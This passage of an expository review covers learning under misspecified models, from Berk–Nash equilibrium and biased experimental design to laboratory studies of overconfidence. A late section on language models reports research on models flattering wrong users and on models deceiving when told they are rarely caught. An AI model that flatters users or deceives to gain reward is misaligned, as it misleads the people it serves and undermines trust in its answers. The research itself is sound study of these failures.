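- If, for some q, θ strictly q-dominates every other hypothesis at all beliefs near certainty of θ, then beliefs that start close enough converge to θ with probability as near one as desired.
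- If some other hypothesis strictly q-dominates θ at all those beliefs, the agent's belief is sure to leave the region.

Neither part requires strict dominance at the point of certainty itself.

For some problems, Frick and colleagues also prove convergence from every starting belief by eliminating hypotheses in stages. At each stage they remove any hypothesis that fits worse than some remaining one, whatever the agent believes about those that remain. The surviving hypotheses end up with all the posterior probability. This result requires continuity at every belief, but it extends to a continuum of hypotheses.

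They apply it to a myopic seller that misjudges the slope of demand. Suppose average demand at price x is 12 − 2x, but the seller is certain that each unit increase in price reduces demand by only 1. It knows that the intercept is between 0 and 12, and charges half its estimate of the intercept. At price x, the best-fitting intercept is 12 − x. The seller never charges more than 6, so intercepts below 6 always fit worse than 6 does. Once those are eliminated, prices lie between 3 and 6 and the best fits between 6 and 9. The next stages leave intercepts from 7.5 to 9 and then from 7.5 to 8.25, and the range converges to 8. The seller ends up charging 4 and selling an average of 4 units, as it expects. It earns an average of 16, but could earn 18 at a price of 3.

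### How a small error can decide what the agent learns

The power argument matters most when an agent collects less evidence as it becomes more certain. Frick and colleagues consider someone who pays for feedback about their own ability. Higher effort a makes the feedback more informative but costs more.

Suppose the true chance of good feedback is 0.3 + 0.3a, where a is effort, but the agent believes it is 0.25 + θa, where its ability θ is either 0.3 or 0.5. The true ability is 0.3, so the agent's only error is to underestimate the base rate, the chance of good feedback at zero effort, by 0.05. The agent therefore attributes too much of the good feedback to its ability. The last column shows the average change per round in the log-odds of the false value 0.5 against the true value 0.3.

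| Effort | True chance | Chance if θ = 0.3 | Chance if θ = 0.5 | Average change in log-odds of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.55 | −0.0048 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.375 | +0.0056 |
| 0.05 | 0.315 | 0.265 | 0.275 | +0.0023 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

At high effort, the true value fits better because a difference of 0.2 in ability has a large effect on feedback. At low effort, overestimating ability partly makes up for underestimating the base rate. The false value fits better at every positive effort up to about 0.5, and it fits perfectly at 0.25.

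Feedback is useful only to an agent that is unsure, so effort shrinks towards zero as the agent approaches certainty of either 0.3 or 0.5. Near both values the evidence favours 0.5, so an agent that is almost certain of 0.3 tends to move away from that belief. If the agent makes some effort whenever it is unsure, its belief converges to 0.5 with probability one.

Berk–Nash equilibrium does not show this, because at zero effort both values predict 0.25 and fit equally well, so certainty of either one is an equilibrium. But for any q between 0 and 1, the value 0.5 strictly q-dominates 0.3 at every positive effort up to 0.25. If θ were 0.5, the likelihood under 0.3 divided by the likelihood under 0.5 would average one, so the qth power of this ratio would average less than one. At these efforts, good feedback lowers the ratio and is at least as likely in truth as it would be with θ = 0.5, so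 the true average of the qth power is also less than one.

The same happens with smaller errors. If the agent's base rate were 0.299, the false value would fit better only at efforts below about 0.01, but its effort would still fall into that range as the agent approached certainty. Frick and colleagues prove that any underestimate of the base rate makes the agent certain of the highest ability it considers, whatever the truth, and that any overestimate makes it certain of the lowest. They assume that the agent would learn the truth if its base rate were correct, which requires very small amounts of feedback to be easy enough to get.

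The result describes the agent's beliefs in the limit and does not bound how long they take to get there. With a tiny error, the agent could stay nearly certain of the truth for a very long time before chance moved its beliefs away. The result also depends on a penalty for getting feedback. Without that penalty, the agent would always choose the greatest possible effort. At an effort of 0.6, the evidence favours the true value, so even an error of 0.05 would not prevent learning.

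Frick and colleagues find the same fragility when consumers decide one after another whether to adopt a new product and learn from earlier choices. If consumers even slightly underestimate how willing others are to take risks, they eventually become certain that the product is as safe as they consider possible.

The theorems about certainty do not cover beliefs that stop changing while the agent is still unsure which hypothesis is true. In McLennan's problem, for example, the seller's belief stops changing because the price the seller charges is no longer informative. Whether this happens can depend on how patient the agent is.

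### Patience can keep beliefs moving

*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) studies an agent that has two hypotheses and that acts and observes its payoffs in continuous time. In the main example, a seller chooses among three prices, labelled −1, 0 and 1. The table gives average payoffs per unit of time on a shifted scale, so a negative payoff need not mean a loss.

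| Action | Payoff under θ₁ | Payoff under θ₂ | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

Action 1 is best under θ₁, but its true payoff of −1.3 is closer to the −3 that θ₂ predicts, so taking it makes θ₂ more likely. Action −1 likewise makes θ₁ more likely. Action 0 pays less than the seller expects, but both hypotheses are wrong about it by the same amount, so taking it doesn't change the belief.

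Let p be the seller's probability for θ₁. The seller expects 4p − 3 from action 1 and 1 − 4p from action −1. A myopic seller therefore takes action 0 whenever p is between 1/4 and 3/4. If it starts with p above 3/4, the results of action 1 push p down until it reaches 3/4. The seller then switches to action 0, and its belief never changes again. The paper states that an impatient seller's belief converges to 1/2, but its proof implies that the belief stops changing as soon as action 0 becomes optimal.

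A patient seller views intermediate beliefs differently. At p = 1/2 it expects −1 from either informative action, but it also expects those actions to reveal which hypothesis is true, after which it could earn 1 indefinitely. Let r be its discount rate and v the variance of the noise per unit of time. The solution derived by Fudenberg and colleagues implies that the seller expects an average discounted payoff of

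2 / √(1 + rv/2) − 1

from never taking action 0. This is positive when r is below 6/v. Such a seller alternates between 1 and −1 forever. Each time its belief approaches certainty, the results push it back, and the seller again sees a large gain from finding out which hypothesis is true.

With a correct model this could not continue, because the belief would converge and the seller would no longer expect to gain from more information. Here the patient seller always earns −1.3, while the myopic seller earns −0.3 once it has stopped. If rv is 2, the patient seller expects 0.41 at p = 1/2, so its plan looks better than taking 0 even though it actually earns 1 less per unit of time.

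Patience can matter here because action 0 is not uniformly strict. Two hypotheses tie for the best fit under that action, and an agent certain of either one would prefer another action. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, when there are only two hypotheses, greater patience can stop beliefs from converging but never makes them converge when a less patient agent's beliefs do not.

The patient seller also shows why frequencies can converge to something other than a Berk–Nash equilibrium. By symmetry, the seller takes actions 1 and −1 equally often in the long run, and at those frequencies the two hypotheses fit equally well. No single belief makes both actions optimal for a myopic agent, because they are equally good at p = 1/2, where action 0 is better than either. But each is optimal under a different belief, and Esponda and Pouzo call such a pattern a generalized Berk–Nash equilibrium.

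### Bounds without convergence

Sometimes a proof only needs to identify which actions the agent will eventually stop taking. Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, adapt the idea of rationalizability from game theory. In a game, an action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of actions that are not optimal under any belief about the other players' remaining actions.

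For any set S of a single agent's actions, let Γ(S) be the set of actions that are optimal under some belief that puts all its weight on the hypotheses that best fit data from some mixture of actions in S. The set S is self-justified if Γ(S) contains S. The largest self-justified set is the set of Berk–Nash rationalizable actions, which one can find by starting with all actions and applying Γ repeatedly. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, with probability one, this set contains every action that the agent takes or approaches infinitely often, whether or not the agent's behaviour converges.

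If only one action remains, the agent's behaviour must converge to it. For the seller with demand 12 − 2x, the surviving prices lie first between 3 and 6, then between 3 and 4.5, and finally only 4 remains. In this example the procedure matches Frick and colleagues' elimination of hypotheses, but it also applies to problems with finitely many actions, where the agent's choice can jump as its belief changes. In games where the players' models are correct, the set of surviving actions is never larger than the set given by the correlated version of ordinary rationalizability, and Esponda and Pouzo show that the two sets are the same when there are two players.

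The bounds can be loose. Both of the monopolist's prices are rationalizable, so rationalizability does not imply that it charges the high price only once in 36 rounds. Even when behaviour converges, the rationalizable set may contain much more than the limit. Suppose demand is 12 − 3x, and a seller that is again certain the slope is −1 believes the intercept is between 5 and 8. It considers prices from 2.5 to 4. If its past prices average x, the best-fitting intercept is 12 − 2x, or 5 if that is larger. Applying Γ once removes the prices above 3.5, and applying it again removes nothing more.

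Yet the seller's price converges. If the price has averaged 3.4 over many rounds, the seller estimates the intercept to be close to 5.2 and charges about 2.6, which lowers the average. Similarly, if the average is below 3, the seller charges more than 3, which raises it. The average therefore settles at 3, and so does the price.

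## Data chosen for information under a wrong model

Sellers and advertisers often stay wrong because a useful experiment would cost them more than they expect to gain from it. An agent whose only goal is to learn doesn't face this tradeoff, so it can always run the experiment it expects to teach it most. But it uses its model to choose that experiment, so a wrong model can lead it to collect the wrong data.

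### Expected information gain

Let x be an experiment, such as a dose to give or a place to take a measurement. Its expected information gain is the KL divergence of the posterior from the current belief μ, averaged over the outcomes the agent expects:

EIG(x) = Σy Q̄(y | x) KL(μ(· | x, y) ‖ μ)

Here Q̄(y | x) is the agent's own prediction, the average of its hypotheses weighted by its belief. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956. It equals the expected fall in entropy, which Li and colleagues' curious agent weighs against cost. Statisticians call the practice of choosing experiments to maximize it Bayesian experimental design. The formula can also be written as

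EIG(x) = Σθ μ(θ) KL(Qθ(· | x) ‖ Q̄(· | x))

By this measure, an experiment is therefore more informative the more the hypotheses disagree about its outcome. Neither formula includes the true distribution Q.

Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses. Both give experiment A a success rate of 0.5, but one gives experiment B a rate of 0.3 and the other gives it 0.7. The expected information gain is zero for A and 0.08 nats for B, so the agent runs B. If the true rates are 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, the agent becomes nearly certain of the hypothesis that is right about B. It never runs A, where the true rate would fit the data better than either hypothesis by an average of 0.37 nats of log-likelihood per trial. Giving information gain more weight would not lead the agent to run A, because A's expected gain would still be zero.

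The measure also counts every large change of belief as a gain, even a change towards a false belief. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) call this kind of assessment self-referential. It assumes that the agent's model generates the data, so an agent with a wrong model will overstate how much it learns.

### A straight line through a curve

Suppose the truth is y = x² plus some noise, for x between −1 and 1, but the agent's model contains only straight lines with normal noise of known variance σ². Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, derive the expected information gain for models of this kind. It can be written as

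EIG(x) = ½ log(1 + v(x)/σ²)

where v(x) is the variance of the agent's belief about the line's height at x. The agent therefore measures wherever it is least sure of the height. For a straight line, v(x) is a quadratic that curves upwards, so it is always largest at one end of the interval.

For example, let σ² be 1, and let the prior give the intercept and the slope independent variances of 1. Then v(x) is 1 + x², and a measurement has an expected gain of 0.55 at either end and 0.35 in the middle. If the agent measures at 1, v falls to 2/3 there and in the middle but is still 2 at −1, so the agent measures at −1 next. It keeps measuring the two ends in pairs. Because v(x) does not depend on the outcomes, the agent could list all its measurements before taking the first one, and no result can make it measure in the middle.

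The curve's height is 1 at both ends, so the agent's line converges to y = 1. An agent that spread its measurements evenly would converge to y = 1/3.

| | Measuring only at −1 and 1 | Measuring evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Line the agent learns | y = 1 | y = 1/3 |
| Mean squared error at the measured points | 0 | 4/45 |
| Mean squared error over the interval | 8/15 | 4/45 |

The error of y = 1 over the interval is the average of (1 − x²)², which is 1 − 2/3 + 1/5 = 8/15. That is six times the error from even sampling, although the line fits the agent's data perfectly. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, then after 100 measurements at the ends the agent would estimate the height at x = 0 to be about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The true height there is 0, so the estimate is wrong by 20 standard deviations, and more data of the same kind would make the agent more confident in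 it.

The agent updates correctly, since the policy cancels from the likelihood and y = 1 is the best fit to the data the agent chose. With normal noise, the divergence of a line at x is its squared error at x divided by 2σ², so y = 1 has zero divergence at both ends and the agent's belief is on-path consistent.

Measuring at only a few points is harmless if the model includes the true curve. An agent that considered quadratic curves would concentrate its measurements at −1, 0 and 1, and would learn the whole curve from those points.

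### When the choice of data does harm

Even for the agent that considers only lines, measuring at the ends has an advantage, because it reduces the effect of noise. Suppose the truth is y = cx² and the agent takes n measurements, starting from a very spread-out prior. Its expected mean squared error over the interval is then approximately

- 8c²/15 + 4σ²/(3n) if it measures only at the ends
- 4c²/45 + 2σ²/n if it measures evenly

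Measuring at the ends is better when n is below 1.5σ²/c², which is 150 measurements if the noise has a standard deviation ten times as large as c. More data reduces only the noise term, so sampling evenly is eventually better. Sloman and colleagues credit 1959 work by George Box and Norman Draper with the finding that optimal designs for linear regression cause bias when the model is wrong.

Sloman and colleagues measure what they call active learning bias as the proportion by which a learner's expected loss, after it has chosen its own data, exceeds the loss of the best-fitting hypothesis. Both losses are averages over a target distribution, meaning the inputs for which the learner will need predictions. The bias therefore depends on the target. For example, if the agent with the straight line only ever had to predict y at −1 and 1, its line would be perfect.

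In the main simulations, the truth was a quadratic curve with random coefficients, measured at inputs between 0 and 100 with noise that had a standard deviation of 100. Each of 1,000 simulated learners took 100 measurements. When the model included quadratic or cubic curves, learners that chose their data for information reached the lowest possible loss, and did so faster than learners that sampled at random. When the model included only straight lines, choosing data for information led to a higher final loss than sampling at random.

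The bias was larger when the best-fitting line had a larger average KL divergence from the truth. Sloman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between the two in a workshop version of the paper. The same measurements add more error when the truth is further from a line. In the example with y = cx², measuring at the ends instead of evenly adds 4c²/9 to the long-run error, so doubling the curvature quadruples the added error. Sloman and colleagues had expected learners with worse models to choose worse measurements, but that can't explain the correlation, because outcomes don't affect the choice of measurements in a linear regression.

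The bias disappeared when the learners assumed a noise standard deviation of 1,000 instead of the true 100, mainly because they spread their predictions more widely. Assuming more noise also slightly changes which measurements a learner chooses, but the bias fell by almost as much when Sloman and colleagues kept the measurements chosen under the lower noise level and changed only the assumed noise.

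This is a limited remedy, since assuming more noise makes the agent less confident in its predictions but hardly changes the fitted line. In the example with y = x², the agent would still predict a height of 1 in the middle. The extra squared error of 4/9 lowers the log-likelihood by an average of 22 units per prediction if the agent assumes a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and by 0.22 if it assumes 1.

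Sloman and colleagues also simulated a learner that asks a person to accept or reject gambles, where earlier answers do affect which question comes next. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight each payoff by its probability. If the simulated person followed that theory, choosing questions for information made learning faster. If the person instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which adds distorted probabilities and a stronger reaction to losses, the learner predicted choices worse than one that asked random questions. The bias again tended to grow with misspecification, but the relationship was weaker than in the straight-line example.

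### Separating the sources of error

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split a learner's mean squared error on the target distribution into three parts. Write f* for the true function, f̄ for the best-fitting function in the model and f̂ for the one the learner arrives at. Then

error = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

For the agent that measures only at the ends, the three parts are 4/45, 4/9 and 0, which add up to 8/15. The 4/45 is the error of the best-fitting straight line, and the 4/9 comes from the choice of data. The last part is zero for every linear regression, because the errors of the best-fitting line average zero and are uncorrelated with x. In other models it can have either sign, so a learner's estimation error can add to the error of the best fit or partly offset it. But if f̂ belongs to the model, the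 total cannot fall below the error of f̄, which is the smallest the model allows.

Tang and colleagues tested this with the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x² for x between −4 and 4, taking ten measurements in each of 20 runs. Learners that fitted a line predicted worse when they chose measurements for information than when they chose at random. Learners that fitted a quadratic did about equally well either way. Applying the calculation for y = x² to this curve suggests how large the difference could be. On this wider interval, a line fitted only at the ends has a mean squared error of about 34, compared with 5.7 for the best line.

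In a second test, the learner had to find two sound sources using a model with the wrong source strength and background level. Its prediction error rose slightly as it took more measurements, even though the measured locations became more representative of the places where it would be tested. Unrepresentative data therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues suspect that the learner's estimation errors reinforced its model's errors.

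### Wrong noise and a wrong mechanism

A model can also be wrong only about the noise. Abdulsamad and colleagues simulated an experimenter who correctly assumes that average outcomes lie on a straight line but wrongly assumes normal noise, when the real noise produces extreme values more often. Over 10,000 simulated experiments, the typical error in the line's estimated coefficients was 0.257 with the most informative measurements and 0.682 with random ones. The wrong model still leads to good measurements here because the true line fits best at every point, so the choice of data can't make a different line fit better.

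In a second problem, an experimenter divides subjects between two versions of a product to compare their success rates. Abdulsamad and colleagues found almost no benefit from choosing the most informative division, which gave an error of 0.106, compared with 0.109 for a random one. The experimenter assumes that subjects respond independently at their version's true rate, but in the simulation each group has its own rate, which varies around the true one. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true rate is 0.5, the result from a group of 400 subjects typically misses the true rate by about 0.10. The experimenter believes the typical miss is 0.025, so a 95% credible interval contains the true rate only a little over a third of the time. Adding subjects to the group narrows the interval but makes it little more accurate. The standard posteriors were severely overconfident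 in the simulations of both problems.

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, compare the effects of outliers with those of a wrong noise distribution. In one of their four test problems, the learner takes 30 measurements of signal strength to locate two hidden objects. When outliers contaminated some of the measurements, the standard learner misjudged which areas needed more exploration, and in one illustrated example it failed to locate both objects. When the noise distribution was only slightly wrong, the standard learner worked well.

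A standard learner uses its model both to choose experiments and to interpret the results, and Barlas and colleagues tried to separate the effects of a wrong model on each. They gave some learners an updating rule that reduces the influence of suspicious data but let them choose measurements by the ordinary expected information gain. When the data contained outliers, these learners predicted less accurately than learners that also allowed for suspicious data when choosing what to measure. The same was true in a test about drug concentrations. The researchers conclude that better analysis does not remove all of the harm from a wrong model, because some of it comes from the learner's choice of data.

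A wrong model of the underlying mechanism can also mislead the choice of data. Yang, Dong and Wu (2026), in *Bayesian Experimental Design for Model Discrepancy Calibration*, examine whether KL divergence adds to the problem by comparing it with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn the prior into the posterior. In a standard source-location problem, the KL criterion led to faster learning when the model was right, but tended to concentrate the posterior on the wrong area when the model was wrong. The Wasserstein criterion kept more probability near the true source in that case. The difference was smaller when they averaged over the outcomes the model predicted, as an experimenter has to do before seeing the data.

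Choosing experiments by Wasserstein distance can also select the wrong one. Suppose a prior is uniform between −1 and 1. A posterior with all its probability at 0 is 0.58 from this prior, while one split evenly between 0.4 and 0.8 is 0.73 from it. The second posterior leaves more uncertainty but gets the higher score, because more of the probability has to move a long way.

*Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design* (Yang, Chen and Wu, 2025) simulates a sensor that searches for the source of a contaminant. The sensor takes five measurements and can move only a short distance between them. The model has the wrong formula for how the source's strength falls off with distance. With standard design and no correction to the model, the posterior's high-probability area did not include the true source.

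They then let the learner adjust the formula after each measurement, using the data it had collected to find the source. For the first three measurements, the high-probability area moved closer to the true source. But the learner had chosen the third measurement as the most informative about the source's location, and it was a poor guide to the error in the formula. The adjustment based on it made the next two location estimates worse. When the researchers instead adjusted the formula at that stage using a measurement from a different place, the later estimates improved considerably.

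## Experiments with people and AI agents

A learner who stays wrong despite plenty of feedback may have a model that excludes the truth, may never have tried the action that would reveal the error, or may have the evidence and not use it. Experimenters can distinguish these causes by changing what the learner sees. Seeing results from the untried action should help a learner who explored too little, and a clear summary of the data should help one who overlooked it. Neither intervention should fully correct a learner whose model excludes the truth.

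### Two hundred rounds of feedback

*Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) tests whether experience corrects base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a test result. Students judged projects with a 15% success rate, using a test that is right 80% of the time. The chance that a project succeeds after testing positive is 0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or about 41%, but people who ignore the base rate say 80%.

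In each of 200 rounds, students could see a new test result, whether that project had succeeded, and a record of all earlier rounds. One group of 64 knew the base rate and the test's accuracy, and another group of 64 knew neither. Other groups got extra help.

| Group | Average answer after 200 rounds (correct: 41%) |
|---|---|
| Knew the numbers | 54% |
| Did not know the numbers | 46% |
| Knew the numbers, and learned after round one if their answer was wrong | 43% |
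| Knew the numbers, and saw a running summary of success rates | 44% |
| Did not know the numbers, and saw the summary | 41% |

The students who knew more did worse. In the first round, 56% of them ignored the base rate completely, and these students accounted for the difference between the first two groups. In the informed group, 13% gave the same answers that ignored the base rate in both the first and last rounds.

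Too little exploration can't explain this, because the feedback didn't depend on what students answered. Lack of evidence can't explain it either. A typical student saw about 59 positive tests, of which about 24 were successes, while a rate of 80% would predict 47. Those results are about three billion times as likely at a rate of 41% as at 80%, so a Bayesian who had given the right answer even a one-in-a-million chance would have switched to it. Students who had ruled out every other answer would not have switched, but few can have done so, because most learned from the same kind of feedback after a message at the end of round one told them only that they were wrong.

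Many had stopped looking. In another pair of groups, students could lock in their answers for all remaining rounds, although this didn't let them leave early. Half of those who knew the numbers locked in their answers within 20 rounds, compared with 6% of those who didn't know them. Esponda and colleagues also fitted a learning model to the answers about positive tests. In this model, the average informed student gave the first answer as much weight as about four observations, but learned from the 59 positive tests as if they were only six. A student who gave the first answer the same weight but used all 59 tests would have moved from the average first answer of 64% to about 43%.

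By one estimate, confidence and inattention contributed about equally to the difference between informed and uninformed students. The two are hard to separate completely, because someone who is sure of an answer has little reason to study the feedback.

A final problem tested whether students had corrected their reasoning or only their answer. By then, both groups had seen processed feedback until nearly everyone's answers matched the data. The researchers then changed the base rate to 95% and the test's accuracy to 85%, and told both groups the new numbers. Of the students who had known the original numbers, 25% ignored the new base rate, compared with 47% of the others. After a negative test, the average answer among those who had known the original numbers was 41%, when the correct answer was 77%. The students' beliefs had become consistent with the outcomes they saw, but many still had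 a faulty model that gave wrong answers when the problem changed.

### When people can see what the other option pays

A second problem in the same study comes closer to a failure to explore. A participant and a computer each vote for one of two options. Option 1 pays $6 and wins if it gets at least one vote. Option 2 pays $10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, and the computer votes for it only when it will pay $10. Voting for option 2 therefore never yields less than $6, because the computer votes for option 1 whenever option 2 would pay nothing. Many people miss this and vote for option 1 because it looks safe.

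Someone who always votes for option 1 gets $6 every time, so the belief that option 2 is risky would be self-confirming. To prevent this, the researchers showed participants, over 99 further rounds, what other people had earned from each option. Each group had 130 participants. Of those who began with option 1, only 43% voted for option 2 in the last round. In a group that had not known the payoffs or the computer's rule, 70% did. Both groups saw the results of option 2, so a lack of data about it can't explain the difference.

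The researchers then described the options in a more complicated way, which made participants less sure of their first answer. Of those who began with the wrong vote, 57% now ended with the right one, and the final results no longer depended significantly on whether people knew the payoffs and the rule.

People also differ in what they look for in data. Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2025), in *Extracting Models From Data Sets*, gave participants identical data and found that they consistently disagreed about which variables predicted the outcome, and that some ignored variables that mattered. Esponda and colleagues cite a field example by Rema Hanna and co-authors, in which Indonesian seaweed farmers kept using the wrong pod size because they never checked how it affected their own results.

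### Overconfidence in the laboratory

None of these experiments let people's choices determine their feedback. Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, did, in a test of the model by Heidhues and colleagues in which an overconfident agent blames its circumstances for poor results. The 171 subjects, all men and mostly students in Bonn, took an intelligence test and estimated their rank. They then had four attempts to guess a hidden number Φ between −10 and 10. A guess e earned

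20 + 0.8 × (28.6A + Φ − 0.48 |e − Φ|)

where A is the subject's true rank on a scale from 0 to 1. After each guess, subjects saw this payoff with a small random error.

Suppose the number is 0 and a subject overestimates his rank by 0.15. He starts by guessing 0, as the instructions advise. The payoff is lower than he expects, and if he won't question his rank, he must conclude that the number is about −3. Guessing −3 lowers the payoff further, so he revises his estimate to −5, and after the next result to −6.

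The 79 overconfident subjects followed this pattern. Their second, third and fourth guesses were too low by 3.7, 4.2 and 4.5 on average. In alternate rounds, where feedback depended only on their first guess, the same subjects' errors were 3.1, 2.7 and 2.7, so they did not grow. Since the subjects were equally overconfident in both kinds of round, this is good evidence that errors can grow because people's own actions produce the data.

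The errors were about 40% smaller than the theory predicts, largely because some subjects revised their view of their rank, which the theory doesn't allow. The average overestimate among the overconfident fell from 29 to 16.5 percentiles. Another 155 men played a version in which the payoff depended on someone else's rank. Those who overestimated that person made smaller errors than those judging themselves, by about 1.1 on the last guess, and more of them ended with an accurate view of the rank (27% compared with 18%). Part of the error therefore came from people's reluctance to lower their opinion of themselves.

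A wrong belief about rank doesn't fully explain the growing errors either. The hidden number stayed the same for all four guesses, and the random error in the feedback was never more than 0.18. In the example, the first result points to −3 and the second to −5, and no single number fits both if the subject's rank is as high as he thinks. A Bayesian who remembered both results would have noticed the contradiction. Subjects even had tables listing the payoff for every combination of guess, rank and number. Those whose errors kept growing seem to have explained each new result without checking it against the earlier ones.

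Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020), in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals*, reached a different result with 189 online participants. In each of five rounds, participants answered eight questions, and a computer gave credit for only half of their correct answers, a share they didn't know. The researchers inferred what participants believed the share was from how much they bid to take a further test with accurate marking. After the first round, overconfident participants put the share at about 0.31 on average, and the others put it at 0.76. Over the next four rounds, the overconfident group's estimate hardly changed, falling by a statistically insignificant 0.003 per round.

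Marray and colleagues conclude that overconfident people's mistaken beliefs don't come from how they learn. But their experiment had little chance of detecting the predicted effect, because they first measured beliefs after the first round of feedback. In the earlier example of an overconfident agent choosing its effort, the revisions after the first lower the estimated return by only another 4%. A further fall of that size from 0.31 would be about 0.013, well within the experiment's margin of error. Participants also earned only five cents per credited answer, which gave them little reason to adjust their effort.

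### Flattery as an equilibrium

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of misspecified learning to language models. Language models tend to agree with users who are wrong, and the paper argues that this can be rational for an agent whose model of what people approve of is too simple.

The agent can agree with a user's mistake or correct it. The user approves of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. The agent's model has a single unknown, θ. Each hypothesis says that agreement wins approval with probability θ and correction with probability 1 − θ, so the agent can't conceive of a user who usually approves of both. If it agrees in a share s of rounds, the best-fitting value is

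θ* = s p_S + (1 − s)(1 − p_H)

The agent prefers to agree when θ* is above one half. Since θ* is an average of p_S and 1 − p_H, if both are below one half, then θ* is too, whatever the agent has been doing. Honesty is therefore the only behaviour that can last, in the sense of Berk–Nash rationalizability, exactly when p_H > 0.5 > p_S. An agent that knew both probabilities would be honest whenever p_H > p_S.

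| True approval of agreement, correction | Expected approval of correction after always agreeing | Expected approval of agreement after always correcting | Behaviour that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Honesty |
| 0.6, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Honesty or flattery |
| 0.2, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Neither on its own |
| 0.8, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Flattery |

In the second row, the agent always agrees with users. It correctly expects 60% approval for agreeing, but it expects only 40% for correcting them, when the true figure is 90%. In the third row, whichever action the agent takes, the other soon looks better. There is a mixed Berk–Nash equilibrium in which the agent agrees in 25% of rounds, and a Bayesian agent's behaviour would approach that frequency. Xu and colleagues describe this case as a cycle with no equilibrium, which is true only if the agent must always take the same action.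 In the last row, users really do prefer flattery, so a better model of them would not make the agent honest.

The researchers tested these predictions on six language models released in 2024 and 2025, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. A simulated user made a false statement, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct it. The model then received a score of 1 with probability p_S if it agreed or p_H if it corrected the user, and 0 otherwise. Each run had 50 steps, and the prompt showed only the last ten results. The researchers tried 100 combinations of the two probabilities, with ten runs of each. The results broadly matched the table: the models were reliably honest where p_H > 0.5 > p_S, varied widely from run to run where both probabilities were high, and switched most often where both were low.

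An agent with a correct model that explores too little could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent treats the two approval rates as separate unknowns and at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. It then expects an approval rate of 0.5 from any action missing from its record. If it is myopic, it will tend to keep an action that wins approval more than half the time and drop one that doesn't. Because it sees only ten results, it eventually forgets why it dropped an action and tries it again. This agent's behaviour also changes when either approval rate crosses 0.5. Xu and colleagues compare their results with those of an agent that already knows both rates, but not with this kind of learner.

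A longer record could separate the two explanations. Suppose a language model sees that users approved of 48 out of 80 agreements and 14 out of 20 corrections. An agent with separate rates would estimate approval at about 0.6 for agreeing and 0.7 for correcting, so it would correct the user. An agent with the single unknown would count both the 48 approved agreements and the 6 rejected corrections in favour of agreement, so it would estimate θ at about 54/100 and agree.

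### Deception and instructed beliefs

In a second version of the argument, an agent that deceives earns 100 if it isn't caught and loses 100 if it is, while being honest earns it 10. Deceiving earns more on average if the risk of getting caught is below 0.45. An agent that considers only risks below 0.45 will deceive however often it gets caught, and one that considers only risks above 0.45 will always be honest. A pessimistic agent that considers risks on both sides of 0.45 may stay honest without ever testing its belief.

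In that last case, Xu and colleagues count deception as a behaviour that can persist even when the true risk is above 0.45, but it can't persist in a Bayesian agent. Every attempt at deception provides evidence about the risk and honesty provides none, so enough attempts would raise the agent's estimate above 0.45 permanently.

The researchers gave the same six language models these beliefs through their instructions. The "overconfident" models deceived almost every time, even when they were certain to get caught, and the "pessimistic" ones almost never did, even when there was no risk. But the overconfident models' instructions put the risk of getting caught below 10% and added that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic models' instructions put the risk above 90% and called safety the highest priority. A model that followed its instructions would behave the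 same way, so the experiment can't show that a restricted set of hypotheses was responsible. Leaving out the sentence about rarely updating would make the experiment a better test.

### From a Bayesian to a trained network

These experiments changed only the prompt, not the networks' weights. Xu and colleagues treat the results in the prompt as the agent's data, citing theoretical work on how language models can approximate Bayesian inference from examples. But their theorem about long-run behaviour requires beliefs to concentrate as the record grows, and the record in these experiments stays at ten results. If users approve of agreement 60% of the time, about one in six sets of ten results will contain four approvals or fewer. A set like this would lead an agent with the single unknown to try correcting the user, so the agent would not stay trapped for long.

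Flattery learned in training raises a different problem, because a network doesn't need any beliefs about approval to learn it. In a common training method called policy gradient, the network samples answers, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. If the network agrees with probability s, the average change in its log-odds of agreeing is proportional to

s(1 − s)(p_S − p_H)

This is negative whenever p_H > p_S, so training favours honesty even when both probabilities are above one half. But the change is very small if the network almost always agrees, because it then rarely produces a correction for anyone to rate. With approval rates of 0.6 and 0.9, the change is 250 times smaller at s = 0.999 than at s = 0.5. A network could therefore keep flattering for a long time only because it explores too little. In that case, adding rated examples of corrections should make it more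 honest, even if nothing else in the training changes.

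## Detecting a wrong model from inside and repairing it

None of the agents discussed so far questions whether its model is wrong. Esponda and Pouzo point out that the standard theory of misspecified learning rules this out, and they describe a new strand of research on agents that know their models are approximations. Such an agent has to notice the error and then find a better response than continuing to update.

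### What the agent's own data can reveal

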